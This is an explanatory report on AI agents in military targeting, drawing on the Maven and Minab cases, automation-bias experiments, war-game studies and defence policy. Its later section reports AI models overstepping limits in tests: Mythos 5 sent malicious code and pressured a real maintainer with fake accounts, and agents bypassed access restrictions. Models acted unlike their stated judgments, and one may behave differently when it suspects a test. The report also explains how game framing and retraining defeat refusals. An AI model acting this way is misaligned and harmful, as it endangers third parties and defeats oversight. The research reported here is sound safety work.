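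Armies want language models partly because they can merge conflicting sensor reports. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker measures 38. A language model could work out that the two sensors are probably tracking the same vehicle with different delays and from different angles. Older software reports two vehicles unless it has a rule for that pair of sensors. The model will often be right, but when it is wrong, the officer sees a single track shown as certain instead of two marked as uncertain.

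Older software also filters data, but engineers set its goals and thresholds in advance, for example to raise an alert when something crosses a fence. An agent infers what matters from a plain-language order and can revise that assessment during the mission. Davidovic points out that even if developers write a rule for when the agent must consult a person, the language model may still interpret that rule itself.

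Her account is partly a forecast. She models it on Lattice, a battle-management system from the arms company Anduril, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Anthropic's Claude as an extra reasoning layer inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software at the centre of American targeting in Iran. Nobody has published how many of the seven choices Claude made there.

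The early steps matter even with simpler AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A person ordered the attack, but probably nobody would have considered the vehicle if the software had not detected it.

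### Davidovic's argument

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that agents of this kind displace human judgement even when a person approves every strike. She traces the problem to four features:

- initiative, which lets an agent direct sensors and decide when to ask for help
- interpretation of messy material, such as patrol notes and radio transcripts
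- the ability to break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them
- a memory that changes how it reads new information

Armies want agents because of these features, and the same features move decisions away from people.

Her fairly modest test requires human judgement to be part of the ordinary explanation of why an army struck this target and not another. It is not enough that the strike needed someone's approval. The explanation usually lies in the operation's general aim and the data about the target, so if an agent has interpreted the aim and selected the data, the officer's approval explains very little.

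She compares the officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the mistake happens because the policeman withheld the video.

The comparison is convincing about missing evidence, but it could also imply that commanders who rely on human analysts exercise no judgement. Analysts have always discarded most of what they see, and few people draw that conclusion. However, an analyst's choices are also human judgement, and a commander can ask the analyst to explain them. An agent can answer questions too, but its answer may not describe what drove its choice, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

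Loss of control is therefore a matter of degree. An officer who can open the discarded patrol report and has time to read it has more control than one who sees only the summary. Davidovic's conclusion is strongest for systems that discard material without showing it has been discarded.

She answers two other objections. The first is that people already exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. She replies that an agent which sets its own smaller goals and learns from events moves too far from its developers' intentions for those intentions to explain a particular strike. The second is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She thinks it processes too much, too quickly, for a supervisor to follow without another AI system, which would also interpret and select.

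Davidovic limits her claim to agents that merge data and manage battles in lethal operations. She thinks these cannot meet the "context-appropriate" standard in the 2025 Geneva drafts, now or in the foreseeable future. She rejects a ban as unrealistic because armies and companies are already building, testing and selling such agents, though her view would seem to imply that states should ban them. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

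Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work. In those cases, she says, a final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from better protections. She proposes new tests, including some of people and agents working together, and controls that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. Where human judgement remains, she would limit how far removed it can be from the outcome. The limit would depend on whether the judgement is meant to protect safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions.

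Her first proposal is risky because an army could cite it to abolish approval without replacing it. The idea of controls outside the model is more useful. For example, a fixed program could send every report of civilians near a target, however vague, straight to the officer. This would slow the officer down, but the agent would no longer make the most dangerous filtering decision.

### What AI can improve

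The best argument for including AI in the decision chain is that people without it also miss things. A staff with hundreds of video feeds leaves most of them unwatched, and tired officers make mistakes. More human control over a machine made the outcome worse in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

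Speed is most valuable in defence. Brennan reports that Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat information to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. As in defending a computer network, a false alarm does far less harm than a late one, so it makes sense to let software send such warnings without human approval.

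Targeting with AI also needs fewer staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps used Maven with only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An army could assign some of the freed staff to checking targets, or it could send them elsewhere and keep the faster pace.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, fears the second outcome. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he told O'Connor (2026) that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

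There is little evidence yet that AI targeting has reduced civilian deaths. Shabibi found that recorded harm rose in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. That doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it, and the first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a Centre for European Policy paper, Küsters and Conradie (2026) accept that better precision could protect civilians in theory, but argue that it cannot if the pace of targeting leaves no time to catch errors.

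### Experiments on human checking

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), later a 2024 journal article, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft.

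In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often. The experiment is better evidence about reliance than about error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

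#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
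|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice that the researchers analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Participant did not switch when the AI advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row matters most for targeting. When the advice was wrong, about one cadet in twelve still followed it. The 3.9 per cent figure is low partly because it includes rounds in which the advice was correct.

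Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as distrust of algorithms, but the row probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets did better than the civilians, possibly because of their military training. But the cadets also knew more about AI and had higher practice scores, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, but they say they cannot prove that training caused it.

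Real targeting is harder in ways the experiment could not reproduce. No lives depended on the cadets' answers, and the session took about 12 minutes. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first, which makes it harder to form an independent view.

The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. The other kind, failing to act because the software raised no alarm, is especially relevant to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

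#### What long use of agents does to people

Ten rounds with an adviser also cannot show what happens after months of work with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. An agent produces long plans and reports faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they become worse at noticing mistakes.

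In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to approve. The agent may then get better at obtaining approval without getting better at the task.

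Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments, and much of their evidence comes from programmers and office workers. Soldiers might cope better, since armies already train people to stay alert through boring watches. People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

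Several of their remedies would suit a targeting cell:

- Reviewers record their own assessment before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Supervisors plant known errors among the agent's proposals and check whether reviewers find them.
- Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an output does not benefit from approving it.

An army would have to plant false targets carefully, with a separate barrier to stop anyone from attacking them. But it could then measure how often the reviewer catches a bad proposal, which it cannot learn from a list of approvals.

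### The Controllability Trap

Another approach is to measure human control during a mission and restrict the agent when control weakens. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for doing this with military agents, based on six ways of losing control. An agent may misread an order, accept a correction without changing its behaviour, or give its own evidence more weight than the operator's instructions. A series of small steps may add up to something irreversible. The operator's understanding of what the agent is doing may become outdated, and in a group of agents, one agent's failure may spread to the others.

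Each of the six gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the lowest of them, so a high score in one area cannot offset a low score in another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they switch to a safe behaviour that people chose in advance. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent cannot get out of them by arguing.

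Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The enemy feeds them false signs of a valuable target. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. The overall score drops from its initial 0.92 to 0.58, and all eight drones are limited to reversible actions. The commander then makes that drone rebuild its assessments from trusted sources, and the score recovers.

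Treating control as a matter of degree is better than asking whether a human is in the loop. The numbers in the example are made up, though, and nobody has tested the framework in the field. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration, that they could overload operators, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the drones stop working.

The disagreement score can also mislead because it compares the agent's confidence in each assessment with the operator's, so an operator who copies the agent's view gets a perfect result. The score can therefore detect an agent that resists its operator, but it would miss an operator who has stopped thinking. Detecting that would require something like the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

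### The arithmetic of workload

Suppose an agent proposes 100 targets an hour to one reviewer. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so each target gets 36 seconds, with no breaks. In general:

time per target = 3,600 seconds × number of reviewers ÷ targets per hour

An officer can read a short summary and look at an image in 36 seconds, but would need longer to find out when a satellite took the image or whether another database contradicts it. Ten reviewers working at once would have six minutes for each target. To give each target half an hour, the army would need 50 reviewers at a time, or 150 people in three eight-hour shifts.

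The average time per case can mislead, because a reviewer might spend ten seconds on each of 90 easy cases and four and a half minutes on each of the other ten. But if the agent decides which cases are easy, the reviewer again does not make the most important choice.

Small error rates also add up. If ten of the 100 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer follows wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, the reviewer would approve about 0.8 bad targets an hour, or about 20 a day. This figure is only an illustration, and it could easily be too low for a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first.

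### Gaza

Public knowledge of Israel's targeting software comes mainly from journalists and their anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that reviewers had spent as little as 20 seconds on a person the Lavender system had marked, even though they knew that about 10 per cent of its selections were wrong. Küsters and Conradie, who also rely on press reports, say that another system, Gospel, recommended bombing the homes of junior operatives, and did so faster than human analysts could have.

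The Israeli military disputed the account. In a statement to *The Guardian* that month, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify every target independently.

Later reporting also cast doubt on the early claim that reviews lasted only 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation and conclude that the claim was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

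If that is right, people exercised much of their judgement in advance, for thousands of cases at once. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has made a very serious human decision, but it is different from determining that a particular man is a fighter. Israel has not published records of the approvals, so outsiders cannot establish how carefully analysts checked each name.

### The strikes on Iran

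American officials have been more open about using AI against Iran. US Central Command, which ran the operation, reported that it struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March 2026 that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He presented this as a way for leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post*'s figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary that cites Reuters.

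At a thousand targets in a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Over the 38 days, the average would be just over four minutes. These averages do not show how long reviewers actually spent, because the military has not said how many it had, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for review is exceedingly small and that mistakes will follow.

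#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian media reported 175 deaths.

Early accounts blamed the language model. In April, Küsters and Conradie wrote that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, running inside Maven, had identified the school as a target. They offered thin support for this, citing a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose headline suggested that blaming AI missed a more worrying truth.

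More detailed reports followed in September, when Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the American reporting, lists bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI as causes. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

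Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

The newsletter Erfan (2026) reported the same findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only AI as a cause, although its text also mentions staffing cuts and a weakened office for protecting civilians. The headline goes further than the evidence. If the reports are accurate, the original mistake was a human one made years earlier, and nobody caught it on the day of the strike. The West Point experiment did not test this form of automation bias, in which people assume all is well because the software gives no warning.

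The Pentagon has published no findings on the Iran school strike. The military delayed its intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed by the Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). A separate investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. By late November its results were still secret, so the public account depends on unnamed officials.

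More time for each target might have helped at Minab, since anyone who looked at the 2018 images could have seen the football pitch. But a reviewer with an hour for each target would also have needed access to the database where the analyst had recorded the change, and a reason to look beyond Maven.

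## Whether AI models keep to such limits on their own

A reviewer with 36 seconds for each target will miss some mistakes, so it would help if the model itself refused to propose a forbidden attack. To encourage this, developers take a language model that has learned to write from an enormous body of text and train it further on examples of good answers, including refusals. Many companies also add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If testers switch off the classifiers, they can see how the model behaves with only its training.

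The simplest test is to give a model an illegal order and see whether it refuses. Mavi and colleagues did this in 2025 with orders that violate the law of war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, considers such tests helpful but probably insufficient, because many military decisions fall into legal grey zones and some bad tendencies appear only over a series of decisions.

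### A simulated air war

Toby Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take three actions from a menu of 30, which also included diplomacy and de-escalation. Drinkall set equal numbers of simulations in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

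Half the options were strikes. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase, and five were on dual-use objects: a bridge, a telecom hub, an electric power facility, a port and a railway station. The other five were on targets Drinkall classified as civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

He counted strikes on civilian objects as crossing a red line and strikes on dual-use objects as a grey zone, because the law sometimes allows the latter. He gave each of these ten targets a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, averaged from three real events, such as 10 for the power facility and 210 for the hospital.

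| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

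In each simulation, six countries take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 choices. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But a red line allows no exceptions, and every model crossed it in some simulations. The menu named the targets plainly, so the models could not have mistaken the hospital for a military target.

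The rise in the last two rows also means that the models moved towards deadlier targets as the war went on, because each kind of target has a fixed casualty figure. A test made up of separate questions would miss this change.

The table makes the ranking of the models look more certain than it is. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the dual-use rates did not differ significantly.

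Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and his simulation left out the uncertain information that complicates real targeting. Some of his categories are debatable, since an air force can fly from a commercial airport. The rates therefore cannot predict how often a current military system would propose bombing a hospital, but they are good evidence that the ordinary training of that period did not reliably prevent models from proposing such strikes.

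### Simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have used war games to study escalation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) objects in *AI Arms and Influence* that such studies typically asked for a single decision or used very simple games, so they could not show how reputation and learning shape a crisis.

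Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, designed a longer game for three models released in 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the options, so they had to infer which were more extreme.

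Each side also announced what it intended to do, which could differ from what it did, so Payne could compare threats with actions. Occasionally the software replaced a move with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was unintended.

Payne found that the nuclear taboo, governments' long-standing reluctance to use nuclear weapons, did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked the other side more often than they made it comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

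Deadlines changed the results. Against rivals, GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no time limit and won 75 per cent of those that had one. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A defence ministry that had tested that model only without time pressure would have thought it much safer than it was.

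Each model played only 12 games against its rivals. Every game ended with a winner, usually by knockout, whereas leaders in real crises often settle for a compromise. Drinkall cites another possible weakness of such studies. Emery (2021) hypothesizes that abstract computer war games produce more escalation because they hide the harm to people. A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game might still give cautious advice to a real leader.

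However, real users can also call a request a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was framed as a move in an academic game.

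A model that took part could always choose 0 and launch nothing. But a refusal that disappears when the request is called a game gives little protection in a military headquarters, where staff run war games as part of their job.

Researchers are also broadening the range of decisions they test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

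### The British test of July 2026

The targets in these games were imaginary, but in July 2026 AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI had given the agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5.

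In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. These conditions differ from normal commercial use, so the test is weak evidence about a product with all its safeguards on, but much better evidence about what the training achieves alone.

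During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether that mistake explained its behaviour. They replayed the situation without internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

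An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The sample is small, and the instruction was in the summary. It might work better in the main instructions, where operators would normally put such a rule. Still, a 12 per cent failure rate is far too high for a power station or a hospital network.

The difference between the model's answers and its actions is a serious problem for certifying models as safe. An inspector could ask whether a model would attack a hospital, get the right answer, and learn little about what it would do halfway through a long and difficult task.

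#### Newer models

In the replay, six of the seven models tested often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, a newer model called Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this improvement may be partly because the model more often recognises that it might be in a safety test. If so, its record is weaker evidence of how it would behave when nobody is testing it.

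GPT-6 Astra was left out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. In separate simulations, also run without classifiers, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A government therefore cannot assume that the next version of a model will be more restrained.

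### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. The company found four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
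- using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the effects of the cases it had found to be minimal. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

None of these actions resembles an attack on a power grid, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than earlier incidents. But some happened during internal use rather than evaluations, so artificial test conditions may not explain them all. Getting around access limits would also be dangerous in a military agent meant to stay inside one network.

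Serious cases seem to be rare. Earlier in 2026, Claude acted on the open internet in four cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

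This is reassuring, although Anthropic used its own model to check its own product. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that false reasons for believing an attack is permitted can mislead a monitor as well, because the monitor reads the same reasoning.

### Why a treaty cannot rely on refusal

Even if developers solved all these problems and produced a model that never helped to attack a hospital, a treaty could not rely on it, because governments could use a different model. A state with enough engineers and computing power can train its own model that does not refuse such requests.

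Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy can train the model further on examples of complying with forbidden requests, which can stop it from refusing them. The original developer may never find out. Classifiers don't help, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

Adapting open-weight models for military use is already normal. Scale AI turned Meta's LLaMA 3 into Defense LLaMA, which, according to Drinkall, generates courses of action and helps with strategic planning. This adaptation doesn't show that anyone removed the model's refusals of illegal orders. But an army has a legitimate reason to loosen a public model's refusals, since its officers must ask about weapons and targets, and the retraining could also weaken other refusals. Drinkall also thinks it plausible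 that the harmful tendencies he measured would persist in models retrained for military use.

Even an unaltered model often lacks the information to determine when it should refuse. Whether an attack on a substation is lawful depends on facts that the model gets from the user, who can lie. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 bypassed its training partly by claiming to be doing defensive security testing.

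Their case also illustrates the best argument for refusals. Claude is hosted on servers that its users don't control, so they cannot retrain it, and the provider may notice misuse, as Anthropic did before it banned the hackers' accounts. Many officials and contractors also use hosted models. A refusal could stop one of them from planning a strike on a refugee camp, or at least force the person to involve somebody else. Even imperfect refusals are useful here, especially if the provider investigates repeated attempts.

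But the provider can set different limits for different customers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers that its generally available model, Fable 5, has, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This is reasonable because defenders need to study attacks, but a defence ministry could ask for similar treatment. The limits on the ministry's use would then depend largely on its contract. If the model runs in a classified government cloud, as Claude has since 2024, the provider may also see much less of what the customer does.

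## Enforcement through military rules and company contracts

If an army can train a model to stop refusing requests, the limits that remain are the army's own written policies and its contract with the company that supplies the model. Neither needs Russia's agreement, but a later minister can withdraw a policy as easily as an earlier one issued it.

### Directive 3000.09 step by step

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive bans no weapon. It sets out a procedure for approving one:

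1. Officials decide whether the directive applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and autonomous systems that are not weapons.
2. They classify the weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.
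3. Testers try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who is adapting to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. If machine learning later changes how the system operates, they must test it again.
4. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
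5. Before troops receive the weapon, senior officials must approve it again. This time the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones from objects such as incoming missiles. Non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as jamming, are also exempt. These exemptions are mostly sensible, since the reviews would add little for a ship's automatic gun of a kind that navies have used for decades.

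The waiver is more worrying because it lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which officials are most likely to claim during a war. In response, Congress has required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. But the committees can keep these reports secret, so the public can't tell whether the senior officials have ever refused a weapon.

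#### Where language-model agents fall

The directive applies to a language-model agent only when the agent is part of a weapon. In the power-station example, if the agent passes coordinates to a drone that then attacks without further orders, the two together form an autonomous weapon and should need senior approval. If the agent instead shuts down the station through the station's control network, it falls under the exclusion for cyber capabilities.

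An AI agent that only recommends bombing a turbine hall does not count as a weapon system. If an officer then fires a missile at the hall, the missile does not need senior review either, because a human operator formally selected the target. The Maven targeting system therefore appears to fall outside the review procedure, even though it had far more influence on who was attacked in Iran than most of the weapons the procedure covers.

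The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, because the Pentagon is integrating AI into weapons while people still disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Its head, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo issued two months later set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon aims to have the command operating by October 2027. A single command could make it clearer who is responsible for a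 strike, but it would also be a powerful customer with an interest in quick approvals.

#### British and French policies

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is worded more strictly than US policy. Britain rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But the involvement can consist of setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, so the two countries would probably approve many of the same weapons.

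The bigger difference is that JSP 936, a British defence directive of November 2024, covers military AI in general, including planning software. A British version of the agent that only makes recommendations would therefore fall under a formal policy, which requires senior officers to take responsibility for the use of military AI.

France also rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2021 its defence ethics committee accepted partly autonomous ones, as long as they operate within limits set by a human commander. In all three countries the government applies the policy to itself, and none of the policies gives an outside body the right to check compliance.

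### What the buying rules leave out

Armed forces usually buy language models as software, so the rules for buying software could fill some of the gap. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for human oversight in the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, its main procedure for such purchases. They invented two programmes, one to buy an AI system and one to buy conventional software, and followed both through the planning phase. For each document or decision required of officials, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance.

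The pathway handled general cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well, but it gave weak guidance or none on training data, tracing model versions, when to retrain a model, and what to do when its performance drifts. Rules on human oversight exist, but they are scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the paperwork a programme must complete. A programme office could therefore file every required strategy without recording who must approve the system's proposals, and anything it did beyond the requirements would depend on local habit.

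Lugo and Davis list 20 main documents that buyers may need. Directive 3000.09 is not among them, which is consistent with its focus on weapons. They recommend changing the standard documents and adding a separate track for AI within the existing pathway, whose core instruction dates from October 2020, before the Pentagon was buying chatbots.

These findings are based on the rules rather than real purchases, so a careful purchasing office may do better than they suggest. But local habit is a poor safeguard when so much money is involved. The Pentagon's 2026 portfolio for autonomy and AI was $13.4 billion.

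*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to write human oversight into law. Its main proposal would require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that a person without a few seconds to think will approve the system's choices automatically, and that the rule would make human selection of targets the default.

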